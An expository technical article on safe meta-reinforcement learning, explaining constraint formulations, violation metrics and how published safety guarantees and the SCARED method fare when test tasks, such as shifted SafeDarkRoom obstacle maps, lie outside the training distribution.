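# Constraint satisfaction of meta-trained reinforcement learning agents on out-of-distribution tasks

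## Constrained tasks and agents trained to adapt to them

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts toward behaviour that earns more. Meta-reinforcement learning trains one agent on many related tasks so that it can do well on a new one after little experience. Safe meta-reinforcement learning adds a limit on harm, such as the number of collisions a robot may have in one run, which the agent must also respect on the new task. Researchers in the field mostly have applications in robotics and health care in mind, but most of their evidence comes from small simulated benchmarks.

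When a new task is unlike the training tasks, the agent may violate the constraint, or satisfy it by doing almost nothing. Detecting either failure requires an exact statement of the constraint, and the literature contains several formulations that are easy to confuse.

### A task with a budget

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, write a task as

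$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, r, c, p, p_0, T, \delta).$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. An episode begins in a random state with distribution $p_0$ and lasts $T$ steps. At step $t$ the agent, in state $S_t$, takes an action $A_t$, receives the reward $R_{t+1} = r(S_t, A_t)$, pays the cost $C_{t+1} = c(S_t, A_t)$, and moves to a next state according to the probabilities $p$. The rewards of an episode $\tau$ add up to its return $G(\tau)$ and the costs to its episode cost $G_c(\tau)$. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, $\pi$, and the aim is to

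$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_c(\tau)] \le \delta.$$

The number $\delta$ is the budget for expected cost. Reward does not offset cost, so an expected cost above $\delta$ violates the constraint no matter how high the return is.

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy world called SafeDarkRoom as a benchmark. The agent starts at the centre of a 9×9 grid and perceives only its own position. Reaching the goal cell earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Another 25 cells hold invisible obstacles, and each step onto one incurs a cost of 1. The budget might be 5 collisions per episode.

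This would be easy with a map, but the agent has none and learns where an obstacle is by stepping on it. Obstacles fill about 30% of the cells. Tasks differ in their goal and obstacles but share the same grid and moves. An agent that never leaves the starting cell stays within budget because it steps on no obstacles, but it never finds the goal. Excessive caution means giving up return that a policy within the budget could have earned on the same task with the same information.

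### Meta-training and three ways to adapt

Meta-training exposes the agent to many tasks from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$. In the dark room, $\mathcal{D}$ is the rule that places goals and obstacles; for a robot hand, it might be a range of surface frictions and joint dampings. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) describes the usual setup. The agent trains in a simulator, where it can sample tasks freely and constraint violations are harmless. It is then tested on an unseen task in the real world, where violations matter.

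Meta-training can reduce the number of real interactions needed to find a near-optimal policy. This number normally grows with the number of states times the number of actions. Ni and Kamgarpour report that, with meta-training, it can depend instead on the complexity of $\mathcal{D}$, which is much smaller when the tasks are few or closely clustered. The theorem assumes that the test task comes from $\mathcal{D}$, so it does not cover out-of-distribution (OOD) tasks, which are very improbable or impossible under $\mathcal{D}$.

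How an agent adapts to a new task affects its safety. One common approach is to update the network's parameters. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) looks for starting parameters $\theta$ from which a few gradient steps, $\theta' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J_i(\theta)$, lead to a good policy for task $i$, where $J_i$ is the expected return on that task and $\alpha$ is the step size. On a new task, the agent runs some episodes, computes the gradient, updates its parameters and runs more episodes. *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming* (2023) uses this scheme with a constrained learning algorithm inside it. In the dark room, an agent of this type that hits an obstacle keeps following the same policy until the next update.

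Other agents keep a task belief, a probability distribution over which task they face, and feed it to the policy. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, give the exact version. If $b_t(z)$ is the probability of task $z$ after $t$ steps, and $O_z$ the probability of the latest observation $o_{t+1}$ (reward, next state, safety signal) were $z$ the true task, then Bayes' rule gives

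$$b_{t+1}(z) = \frac{O_z(o_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t)\, b_t(z)}{\sum_{z'} O_{z'}(o_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t)\, b_t(z')}.$$

Each move in the dark room reveals, by a collision or the lack of one, whether a cell holds an obstacle, which rules out every map that differs at that cell. But there are more than $10^{20}$ ways to place 25 obstacles on the 80 cells around the centre, so nobody tracks the belief over maps exactly. Methods such as PEARL and VariBAD instead train a neural encoder to compress the agent's experience into a short vector, which the policy uses as its belief.

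In-context reinforcement learning uses no explicit belief about the task. The policy $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid S_t^k, H_t^k)$, usually a Transformer (the network type behind language models), takes the context $H_t^k$ as an extra input. This context holds the states, actions, rewards and costs of all earlier episodes on the task and of the current episode $k$ up to step $t$. The parameters stay fixed after meta-training, so any improvement has to come from the growing context. Developers train such networks either to imitate recorded learning histories of another algorithm, which is called algorithm distillation, or by reinforcement learning across many tasks. The safe versions also receive the cost budget that remains in the episode, the "cost-to-go", so that the user can ask for more or less caution at test time. A common hypothesis is that the network runs something like a learning algorithm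 as it processes the context. If it has a belief about the task, that belief is implicit in its activations, and an observer cannot read it directly.

### Four readings of "the constraint is satisfied"

Suppose now that a paper claims its agent satisfies the constraint on new tasks. The weakest thing this can mean is satisfaction on average over tasks. Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove bounds on a quantity of this kind. With $N$ tasks, and $\hat\pi_i$ the policy that adaptation produces on task $i$, the condition is

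$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi_i}\big[G_c^{(i)}\big] - \delta_i \Big) \le 0.$$

The terms can be positive or negative, so they can cancel out. For example, an agent with an expected cost of 1 on one map and 9 on another passes with a budget of 5. Costs incurred before the agent reaches $\hat\pi_i$ are not counted. The bounds of Khattar and colleagues also tighten as the tasks become more alike, meaning that one starting policy is close to the best policy for each of them.

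A second reading fixes one task and averages over the $K$ episodes that the agent spends on it:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[G_c(\tau_k)\big] \le \delta.$$

An agent can no longer make up for going over budget on one map by staying under it on another, but on the same map it can still make up for going over in early episodes by staying under in later ones. Suppose an agent uses 12 per episode for ten episodes while it learns the map, then 3 per episode for the next forty. Its average is 4.8, within the budget of 5, even though it used more than twice the budget in each of the first ten episodes.

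Moeini and colleagues close that gap by requiring the limit in expectation in every episode:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[G_c(\tau_k)\big] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } k = 1, \dots, K.$$

Ni and Kamgarpour define a closely related requirement, safe exploration, under which every policy that the algorithm deploys on the test task must meet the constraint in expectation. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, promise constraint satisfaction "at every step", where a step is an update of the policy, not a move in the environment.

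For a limit on the moves themselves one needs the fourth reading, safety at every state. Li and colleagues object to the CMDP precisely because a limit in expectation leaves the agent free to enter unsafe states. They define a function $h_z(s)$ that is negative exactly where state $s$ is unsafe in task $z$, and ask that

$$\Pr\big( h_z(S_t) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } t \big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

for a small tolerance $\varepsilon$. This is strict in one way and lenient in another. A single collision counts as failure. The probability, however, runs over the task distribution as well as over the agent's luck, so a rare map on which the agent always crashes hardly moves it. The dark room also shows where the demand stops making sense: with invisible obstacles, every first visit to a cell is a gamble, and only an agent that stays put can be sure of passing. Safety at every state suits tasks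 in which something observable, such as speed or distance, changes before harm occurs.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists several intermediate forms. One is $\Pr(G_c \le \delta) = 1$, which allows individual collisions but does not allow any episode to exceed the budget $\delta$.

### Three measures of violation

The most common metric in experiments is the mean cost, the average of $G_c$ over episodes. Kwon and colleagues add the violation rate and the excess cost. The violation rate is the fraction of episodes whose cost exceeds the budget, $\Pr(G_c > \delta)$. The excess cost is the average amount over budget, $\mathbb{E}[\max(0, G_c - \delta)]$, with episodes within the budget counting as zero.

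A short calculation links the two. Split the episodes into those over budget and those within it. The second group contributes nothing to the excess cost, and in the first group $\max(0, G_c - \delta)$ is just $G_c - \delta$. So

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, G_c - \delta)] = \Pr(G_c > \delta)\;\mathbb{E}[\,G_c - \delta \mid G_c > \delta\,],$$

or in words, excess cost equals violation rate times the mean overshoot of the violating episodes. Some invented figures for the dark room, with a budget of 5 and ten episodes per agent, show how much the mean can hide.

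| Agent | Episode costs | Mean cost | Violation rate | Mean overshoot | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 in all ten | 4 | 0% | – | 0 |
| B | 6 in six, 1 in four | 4 | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | 22 in one, 2 in nine | 4 | 10% | 17 | 1.7 |

The agents have the same mean cost, but B exceeds the budget slightly in most episodes, while C exceeds it in only one, by a large amount. Which of them is worse depends on whether harm grows with each collision or begins at a threshold, and neither the violation rate nor the excess cost is enough on its own to decide this.

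A limit on the mean cost therefore does little to limit the violation rate. With a budget of 5, an agent that incurs a cost of 6 in five out of six episodes and 0 in the sixth has a mean cost of exactly 5, so it satisfies the expected constraint while exceeding the budget in 83% of episodes. The link is tighter for small budgets because, as Wachi and colleagues note, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe visits. A budget of 0.01 collisions therefore caps the chance of any collision at 1%, while a budget of 5 collisions puts no cap on it.

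Such agents also arise without being deliberately constructed. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) describes a small problem in which going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. Under a limit of $c$ on expected damage, the optimal policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ each time. For $c = 5$, this probability is 5/6, and the policy does more than 5 units of damage in about a third of episodes, exceeding 5 by an average of 6 units in those episodes. A policy that goes left exactly five times and then stops earns the same expected return and never does more than 5 units of damage.

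These measures can lead to different conclusions in real experiments too. Kwon and colleagues compared an algorithm-distillation agent (Safe AD) with a variant, A-Lag, that makes actions with high predicted cost less likely. Both controlled simulated walking robots with a hidden speed limit. On the four-legged Ant, A-Lag went over budget in 18.4% of episodes and Safe AD in 35.6%. Both still had an excess cost of about 2.2, because A-Lag went over by about 12 each time and Safe AD by about 6. On HalfCheetah, A-Lag had the lower mean cost but went over budget more often, in 15.8% of episodes against 12.3%. Budgets varied from run to run in these tests, which is another reason a pooled mean cost can be misleading.

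### Acting before the task is known

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent explores during training and then performs the task it practised, whereas a meta-trained agent explores after deployment. As Moeini and colleagues stress, the meta-trained agent must therefore be safe while it adapts as well as afterwards.

In the dark room the conflict is plain, since the agent learns where obstacles are by colliding with them. The budget serves partly as an allowance for exploration, an idea Kwon and colleagues built into the hand-designed program their agents imitate. While searching for the goal, the program tries an untested move with a probability that falls from 1, when the remaining budget is at its maximum, to 0.1, when none is left. Much of the risk also lay in the early episodes, as A-Lag's violation rate and excess cost dropped after the first episode in all five of their simulated environments.

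Guarantees for this early period need strong assumptions. Ni and Kamgarpour have the agent start with a single policy that meets the constraint on every task in the family, then move toward better policies as it gathers evidence. Such a policy must exist and meet the constraint with some margin, and in a harsh enough family it may be little better than standing still. According to Ni and Kamgarpour, the safe-exploration guarantee of Xu and Zhu assumes that the test task is known, which avoids the difficulty of a hidden map. Li and colleagues describe safety as dependent on the agent's belief, so the same physical position can be safe for an agent that has good reason to think the next cell is free and unsafe for one that does not. On the first step of the first episode, the context contains only the starting state, so the agent's behavior there comes from the tasks it trained on.

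## When a test task lies outside the training distribution

In its first steps on a new task, an agent can rely only on its training, so its safety depends on how that task relates to the training tasks. A new dark-room map may place the goal one cell away from its position in a training map. Another map may have many obstacles in areas that were almost empty in the training maps. Researchers call both cases "unseen" and sometimes "out-of-distribution".

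### Unseen, far away and impossible tasks

The mildest case is an unseen in-distribution task, which is new to the agent but similar to its training tasks. Moeini and colleagues test the simulated walkers HalfCheetah and Ant on target velocities that vary by task. The velocity multipliers range from 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.05, and some are kept out of training. An agent that meets 0.75 for the first time has usually practised slightly slower and slightly faster versions of the same task. They describe such tasks as more straightforward than out-of-distribution (OOD) tasks, although the captions of their result plots use "OOD" for every environment.

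A test task can be easy even if it was held out of training. In a chessboard example from Moeini and colleagues, training puts the goal only on black squares and testing puts it only on white ones. Every white square has black neighbours, so an agent may reach a white goal by interpolation, blending routes it already knows. The agent must extrapolate when test goals lie beyond the region that training covered, for instance when training goals stay within two cells of the start and test goals sit in the corners.

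The support of the training distribution $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of tasks it can produce. Whether a task lies in the support does not determine whether the agent must interpolate or extrapolate, so a task outside the support can still be easy and a task inside it can be hard. The white squares lie outside the support because they have probability zero in training, yet the agent only needs to interpolate to handle them. Now consider a rule that places obstacles mostly near the centre but gives every cell some chance of containing one. A map with 25 obstacles along the walls lies inside the support of that rule, but it may still require extrapolation.

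A map is OOD only with respect to some feature that training maps almost never have, such as a large number of obstacles near the walls. Low probability alone doesn't make a map OOD, because there are more than $10^{20}$ possible maps and every one is improbable, including those the agent trained on.

### Shifts in goal, dynamics, cost and budget

Ni and Kamgarpour compare two tasks component by component. Their distance between tasks $i$ and $j$, which they adopt from earlier work, is

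$$d(i,j) = \max\Big\{ \|r_i - r_j\|_\infty,\ \|c_i - c_j\|_\infty,\ \mathrm{TV}(p_{0,i}, p_{0,j}),\ \max_{s,a} \mathrm{TV}\big(p_i(\cdot \mid s,a),\, p_j(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \Big\}.$$

The first two entries are the largest gap between the reward functions and the largest gap between the cost functions. The others compare where episodes start and where actions lead, using the total variation distance,

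$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|,$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no outcome in common. The budget has no entry of its own because Ni and Kamgarpour fold it into the cost function.

A goal shift changes the reward and can also increase collisions. In the dark room, the goal moves from near the centre to a corner while the obstacles stay in place. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, so a goal that takes longer to reach leaves more time for collisions, even under a fixed policy. If episodes had a fixed length, that policy would incur the same collisions wherever the goal was. An agent that adapts may also search longer and cross more cells on the way.

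Ni and Kamgarpour's experiment can illustrate a dynamics shift. Their agent crosses a 7×7 grid with unsafe regions in the third and fifth columns, where each entry incurs a cost of 10. At noise level $i$, the agent makes its intended move with probability $1-i$ and otherwise moves in a random direction. At low noise, the best policy takes a shortcut up the fourth column, between the unsafe regions. At higher noise, the shortcut becomes too risky, and the best policy takes the longer route along the boundary. Training covers noise levels from 0 to 0.5. A test at 0.8 would keep the same map, goal and costs but shift the dynamics outside the training support.

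A shift in the cost function changes what counts as harm. Suppose a walking robot is trained with speed limits between 50% and 100% of some reference speed, then deployed with a limit of 30%. Even a cautious robot that walks at half the reference speed, which satisfied every limit in training, immediately violates the new one. Its body and surroundings look normal, so the only evidence of the change is the cost signal, which arrives after the harm.

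A budget shift changes how much cost the user will accept but not the environment. Agents that receive the remaining budget as an input can at least observe this change. Moeini and colleagues trained their dark-room agent, SCARED, on budgets of 1 to 15 collisions and tested it on budgets of 1 to 10, so their test involved no budget shift. Giving that agent a budget of zero or 40 collisions would create one.

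Ni and Kamgarpour's distance is a coarse measure for maps. If one obstacle moves by one cell, the cost function changes by 1 at two cells, and the distance between the old and new maps is 1. If all 25 obstacles move, the distance is still 1. The distance therefore doesn't capture similarity between maps in any sense that would help an agent, which is a problem when a guarantee needs training tasks that are close to the test task.

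### Moving obstacles from the centre to the edge

Moeini and colleagues wanted a benchmark that interpolation could not solve. Earlier dark-room experiments spread goals over the whole map and merely held some of them out, as on the chessboard. In the new design the rule that places obstacles changes between training and testing. With $d$ now standing for a cell's distance from the centre, the probability that an obstacle lands on the cell is

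$$P_{\text{train}} \propto e^{-\alpha d}, \qquad P_{\text{test}} \propto e^{\alpha d}.$$

The number $\alpha > 0$ sets how strongly obstacles and goals are concentrated near the centre in training and near the edge in testing. Moeini and colleagues use this design in the SafeDarkRoom grid and in SafeDarkMujoco, a version in which a simulated robot moves continuously. The agent cannot sense the goal or obstacles from a distance in either environment. The test tasks change the reward and cost functions together, but the agent's moves have the same effects as in training.

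In a corridor of five cells, the middle cell has distance 0, its neighbours have distance 1 and the end cells have distance 2. With $\alpha = 1$ and a single obstacle, the training weights are $1$ for the middle cell, $e^{-1}$ for each neighbour and $e^{-2}$ for each end cell, and all five add up to 2.006. The corresponding test weights are $1$, $e$ and $e^2$, and all five add up to 21.215. Dividing each weight by the sum of its set gives the probabilities.

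| Distance from centre | Number of cells | Training probability, each cell | Test probability, each cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.498 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.128 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.067 | 0.348 |

The total variation distance is the sum of the differences where training has the higher probability. That is 0.451 at the centre plus 0.055 at each neighbour, or about 0.56. The distributions differ a good deal but overlap, since about one training obstacle in seven lands on an end cell, where most test obstacles are.

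Moeini and colleagues support the design with a proposition. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the total variation distance between the training and test distributions goes to 1, its maximum, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, goes to infinity. In that limit, every training obstacle sits on the centre cell and every test obstacle sits in a corner, so the two distributions do not overlap. The limit is unusable as a benchmark, though, because the agent starts on the centre cell. At any finite $\alpha$, both rules give every cell a positive probability, so they have the same support, and the proposition does not show how far apart they are.

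The experiments used $\alpha = 0.5$. For one obstacle on the 9×9 grid, the calculation used for the corridor then gives a total variation distance of about 0.49. The 37 cells nearest the centre, up to a distance of about 3.2, receive 72% of the probability in training and 23% in testing. The single goal is placed by the same rule, so more than a quarter of the training goals lie in the outer part of the grid, which makes the goal shift moderate on its own.

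Obstacles are different because each map has 25 of them. If they were placed independently, about 7 on average would land in the outer part of a training map and about 19 in the outer part of a test map, and the total variation distance between the two distributions of whole maps would exceed 0.99. The true distance is somewhat smaller because obstacles cannot share a cell, and crowding pushes some of them out of the favoured region. Still, training hardly ever produced maps with an empty centre and a crowded rim, so "out-of-distribution" is a fair description even though the two distributions have the same support.

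The exact size of the shift is unclear because the benchmark description uses plain distance, as above, while the proof in the appendix uses squared distance. With squared distances and $\alpha = 0.5$, the total variation distance for even a single obstacle would be above 0.99.

### How far an average can drift

Suppose an agent meets its budget on average over the training distribution. Let $f(z)$ be its expected episode cost on task $z$, and suppose no episode can cost more than $C$. If test tasks come from another distribution $\mathcal{D}'$, the change in average cost is

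$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}'}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[f] = \sum_z \big(\mathcal{D}'(z) - \mathcal{D}(z)\big) f(z).$$

Tasks that have become rarer contribute nothing positive to this sum. Tasks that have become more common contribute at most $C$ times their gain in probability, and these gains add up to the total variation distance. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}'}[f] \le \delta + C \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{D}').$$

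With a budget of 5, a maximum cost of 100 and a distance of 0.1 between the training and test distributions, the bound is 15, three times the budget. No tighter bound is possible without further information, because an agent can reach this one. For example, if an agent incurs a cost of 100 on hard maps and 0 on all others, and 5% of training maps are hard, its average training cost is 5. If 15% of test maps are hard, the distributions differ by 0.1 and its average test cost is 15.

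The agent in this example never changed, and it had already incurred a cost of 100 on one in twenty training maps. An average over tasks does not bound the cost on any single task. An average of 5 implies only that the expected cost reaches 100 on at most 5% of tasks, and it does not identify which ones. A user who deploys the agent in one building faces a single task, so the average over other buildings is of little use.

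Failure probabilities can shift in the same way, with $C = 1$. If an agent exceeds its budget in 3% of training episodes and the distance between the training and test task distributions is 0.1, it may exceed its budget in up to 13% of test episodes. Li and colleagues' safety probability is also taken over the task distribution, so it can shift too. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the same distance, the chance of entering an unsafe state may rise from 1% to as much as 11%, not counting the effect of any error in the agent's task belief.

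A second bound applies when the training and test distributions share a support. If no task is more than $k$ times as likely in testing as in training, the average test cost is at most $k\delta$, because each task's share of the average grows at most $k$-fold. In the corridor, the end cells gain the most, by a factor of 5.2, so an agent with an average cost of 5 on the training corridors averages at most 26 on the test corridors. The total variation bound, with a maximum cost of 100, is 61. For tasks outside the support, no finite $k$ exists. For full dark-room maps, $k$ is finite but extremely large, since the factors for the separate obstacles multiply, and the total variation distance is close to 1. Neither bound is then more informative than the maximum episode cost, $C$.

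### Premises of four guarantees

Four groups have published guarantees for safe meta-reinforcement learning, and an OOD task affects each of them differently.

Khattar and colleagues assume the least about where tasks come from. Their tasks arrive one after another, and the theorem does not require a common distribution. On each task a constrained learning algorithm runs for $M$ steps. It improves the reward while the limits hold, and when a limit is broken it works on reducing that cost. Between tasks, a meta-learner adjusts the starting policy. After $N$ tasks the average violation is at most of the order

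$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{M}} \sqrt{\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{E_N}{N} + \hat{D}^2},$$

where $E_N$ collects estimation errors and $\hat{D}^2$ is the average KL divergence between the policies learned on the tasks and the best common starting policy. An OOD task violates no premise here. It makes $\hat{D}$ larger and the bound looser.

The guarantee still holds across tasks, but not for the new task alone, because familiar tasks that end up under their limits can offset an unfamiliar one that ends up far over. Each task also has its own bound, which shrinks as $M$ grows, so the learning algorithm will eventually control the cost on an unfamiliar task. How soon depends on the starting policy. Khattar and colleagues require that policy to give every action a minimum probability, because otherwise the divergence could be infinite. With four actions and a minimum of 1%, the divergence at a state can reach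 $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, compared with at most $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$ for a policy that starts by choosing uniformly at random. The meta-learned starting policy can therefore be worse than a random one on a task that differs enough from the training tasks.

Khattar and colleagues also prove a version of their bound for drifting environments, where the ideal starting policy may change over time. This bound grows with the total distance that policy moves, so gradual changes increase it less than the same number of abrupt jumps.

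*Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*, by Minjae Cho and Chuangchuang Sun, assumes a distribution over tasks. Their agent samples training tasks from it and adapts to each by constrained policy optimisation (CPO). A CPO step replaces reward and cost with linear approximations around the current policy, then looks for the best policy within a small distance of the current one that satisfies the approximate constraint. If there is none, the step ignores reward and only reduces cost. The meta-level update is also constrained, but its constraint applies to the cost averaged over the sampled tasks.

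According to Ni and Kamgarpour, Cho and Sun guarantee that the adapted policy meets the constraint on the test task but do not address safety during adaptation. For this guarantee to hold on a new task, the starting policy must be good enough that a few CPO steps suffice, and the linear approximations must hold over those steps. Cho and Sun note that an update can break the cost limit, and they add a search that shortens the step until the policy is feasible. On an OOD task, the starting policy may not be good enough, since an average over training tasks does not constrain its cost on other tasks. CPO can still move an unsafe starting policy back toward the limit after violations have begun, because it estimates its gradients from data on the new task and compares the measured cost with that task's limit.

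In *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Zhu require the starting policy to satisfy the constraint on every task in the family $\Gamma$ (the set of tasks that the distribution can produce), rather than only on average. If the current policy is safe on the task and the step parameters are suitable, the next adaptation step produces a policy that is also safe and earns at least as much. Under these conditions, every policy during adaptation is safe, which Xu and Zhu call "anytime" safety. The strict version of their method never exceeds the limit, but they compare its return with a deliberately conservative optimum. They compare the relaxed version with the true optimum, but it may exceed the limit by an amount that depends on the task distribution.

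On a task outside $\Gamma$, the starting policy may be unsafe, and the rest of the argument requires it to be safe. However, the step property is not limited to tasks in $\Gamma$. If the starting policy is safe on the new task, and the agent can accurately estimate how its actions affect reward and cost, then every later policy is safe too. The guarantee therefore becomes conditional on the starting policy being safe on the new task, and the direct way to check this is to run the policy and measure the cost.

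This premise is hard to meet for the shifted dark-room maps. At finite $\alpha$ they lie in the support, so they formally belong to $\Gamma$ and the guarantee covers them, but it requires a starting policy that is safe on all of more than $10^{20}$ maps. When Moeini and colleagues trained Xu and Zhu's method as a baseline, they sampled 20 tasks in each of 15,000 rounds, or 300,000 in total, and nearly all of these had crowded centres. A policy that satisfies the constraint on those samples may still violate it on a map with a crowded rim, and the theorem does not rule this out.

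Ni and Kamgarpour state their premises most fully. They assume that the test task comes from $\mathcal{D}$, that some single policy meets the constraint on every task in the family with a margin $\xi$, and that training samples enough tasks that, with high probability, a new task from $\mathcal{D}$ lies within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them. For each sampled task, training stores a near-optimal policy with its predicted reward and cost. It also produces one safe policy for all the sampled tasks.

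On the test task, the algorithm starts with the safe policy. It then picks the stored policy with the highest predicted reward as a candidate. At the start of each episode, it chooses randomly between the two policies, at first with a low or zero probability of choosing the candidate. If the observed averages of reward and cost differ too much from the predictions, it discards the candidate and tries another. If they agree, it increases the probability of choosing the candidate. The theorem covers every policy the algorithm uses during this process.

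An OOD task can break the first and last of these premises while remaining in the support. The collection may leave uncovered a set of tasks with small probability under $\mathcal{D}$, and a test distribution that concentrates on rare tasks may put most of its weight on those uncovered tasks. The "every task" form of Xu and Zhu's premise leaves no tasks uncovered. Coverage is also demanding for maps, because two maps with different obstacles are always at distance 1. With $\varepsilon$ well below 1, a sampled map covers only maps with exactly the same obstacles, so the collection would have to contain most of the maps that $\mathcal{D}$ is likely to produce.

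Some protection extends past the edge of the distribution. In the proof, the cost of the safe policy changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two tasks, where

$$L = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later rewards and costs less weight. By the same reasoning, the safe policy meets the constraint on any task within $\xi / L$ of a training task, whether or not $\mathcal{D}$ could have produced it. The allowance is small. Ni and Kamgarpour's gridworld uses $\gamma = 0.9$, so $L$ is 190. After rescaling so that no single cost exceeds 1, as the theorem requires, the limit in that gridworld is 0.15, and no policy can have a larger margin than that. The bound then tolerates a change in the noise level of about 0.001. A real policy may well tolerate more, but that would have to come from testing. In their experiment Ni and Kamgarpour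 took the optimal policy for noise 0.5, the highest level in the family, as the safe policy. Their ten test tasks came from the training distribution, all the algorithms they compared stayed safe on them, and they list distribution shift as a direction for future work.

The rule for discarding candidates also keeps working on an OOD task, because it compares predictions with what happens, but it needs a lot of data. To avoid discarding good candidates by chance, it allows a gap that shrinks only with the square root of the number of episodes. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a test phase of 10,000 episodes and a failure probability of 5%, the rule needs about 2,700 episodes to detect a gap of 1 between predicted and observed cost, when total cost can reach 10. If the safe policy itself exceeds the limit on the new task, it can keep exceeding it throughout those episodes. If the algorithm eventually discards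 every candidate, it has no rule for what to do next.

### Which shifts the guarantees withstand

When only the goal changes, the central premise of the two strictest guarantees still holds, provided that costs keep accumulating after the agent reaches the goal. A fixed policy's expected cost then depends only on the cost function and the dynamics, which are unchanged. Xu and Zhu's starting policy and the policies that follow from it therefore stay safe, and Ni and Kamgarpour's safe policy keeps its full margin. However, both methods lose the assurance of a good return, since the policies from training may not lead to the new goal.

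The dark room does not meet that condition, because its episodes end at the goal. Ni and Kamgarpour's gridworld does not meet it either, because the agent stays at the goal once it arrives. If the goal moves to a far corner in either environment, a policy that used to arrive early may accumulate more cost on the way and exceed its limit.

A tighter budget reduces a policy's safety margin. A policy that is 2 units under its limit on every training task remains safe if the user lowers the limit by 1, but may not if the user lowers it by 3. New obstacles or dynamics are worse because they change the starting policy's constraint cost by an amount that can't be determined from the training results.

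This analysis does not fully apply to in-context agents. Moeini and colleagues prove that the policies SCARED's update rule leaves unchanged are the solutions of the constrained problem. They do not prove that training reaches such a policy, or establish how the policy behaves on a map unlike the training maps. An in-context agent also has no separate starting policy whose cost is independent of the goal, because it acts on a context that includes earlier rewards. A goal shift can therefore raise its cost even when episodes have a fixed length. The agent keeps searching until it finds the goal, and each unvisited cell may hold an obstacle.

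## Constraint violations measured on shifted tasks

No theorem covers an in-context agent on a map unlike its training maps, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Moeini and colleagues presented the most direct one at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They trained agents on maps with crowded centres, then measured return and cost on maps with crowded rims. Their method, SCARED, achieved higher returns and collided less as it gained experience on a new map. Three baselines did worse, though it is less clear why.

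### How SCARED learns to keep to a budget

SCARED stands for Safe Contextual Adaptive Reinforcement via Exact-penalty Dual. It starts from the requirement that expected cost stay within the budget $\delta$ in each of the $K$ episodes on a task. The standard way to train under such a requirement is to charge the agent for cost. Each episode $k$ gets a price $\lambda_k \ge 0$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and the agent maximises

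$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=1}^K G(\tau_k)\Big] - \sum_{k=1}^K \lambda_k \big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_c(\tau_k)] - \delta\big).$$

Each episode has its own penalty weight, which training raises when the episode exceeds its constraint limit and lowers when it stays under. Training with 50 episodes therefore requires learning 50 weights, and the developer has to fix the number of episodes in advance. If some training runs have fewer episodes, the weights for late episodes receive fewer updates, which makes training unstable.

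A single price for all episodes avoids this but creates a different problem. Suppose the budget is 5 and two episodes cost 8 and 3. The total charge is $\lambda(3 - 2) = \lambda$. The agent can reduce it by cutting the second episode's cost from 3 to 2, although that episode was already within budget and the first is still over. SCARED keeps the single price but charges only for the excess:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=1}^K G(\tau_k)\Big] - \lambda \sum_{k=1}^K \max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_c(\tau_k)] - \delta\big).$$

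The charge in the example is now $3\lambda$, and only a cheaper first episode reduces it. After each improvement of the policy, the price moves according to the worst episode:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\ \lambda + \eta \max_k \big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_c(\tau_k)] - \delta\big)\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The price therefore keeps rising as long as any episode is over budget. The words "exact penalty" refer to a known property of such charges: above some finite price, the best policy for the penalised objective has no excess at all.

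Each training task has a randomly drawn budget. The policy receives the remaining budget as an input, which falls with every cost and resets at the start of each episode. Two critic networks estimate future reward and future cost. Every update pushes the policy toward higher estimated reward. For episodes that went over budget, it also pushes the policy toward lower estimated cost, with weight $\lambda$. The penalty depends on an episode's actual cost, whereas the formula uses the expected cost. An unlucky episode can therefore trigger the penalty even if the policy is within budget on average, which probably makes the agent more careful than the formal constraint requires.

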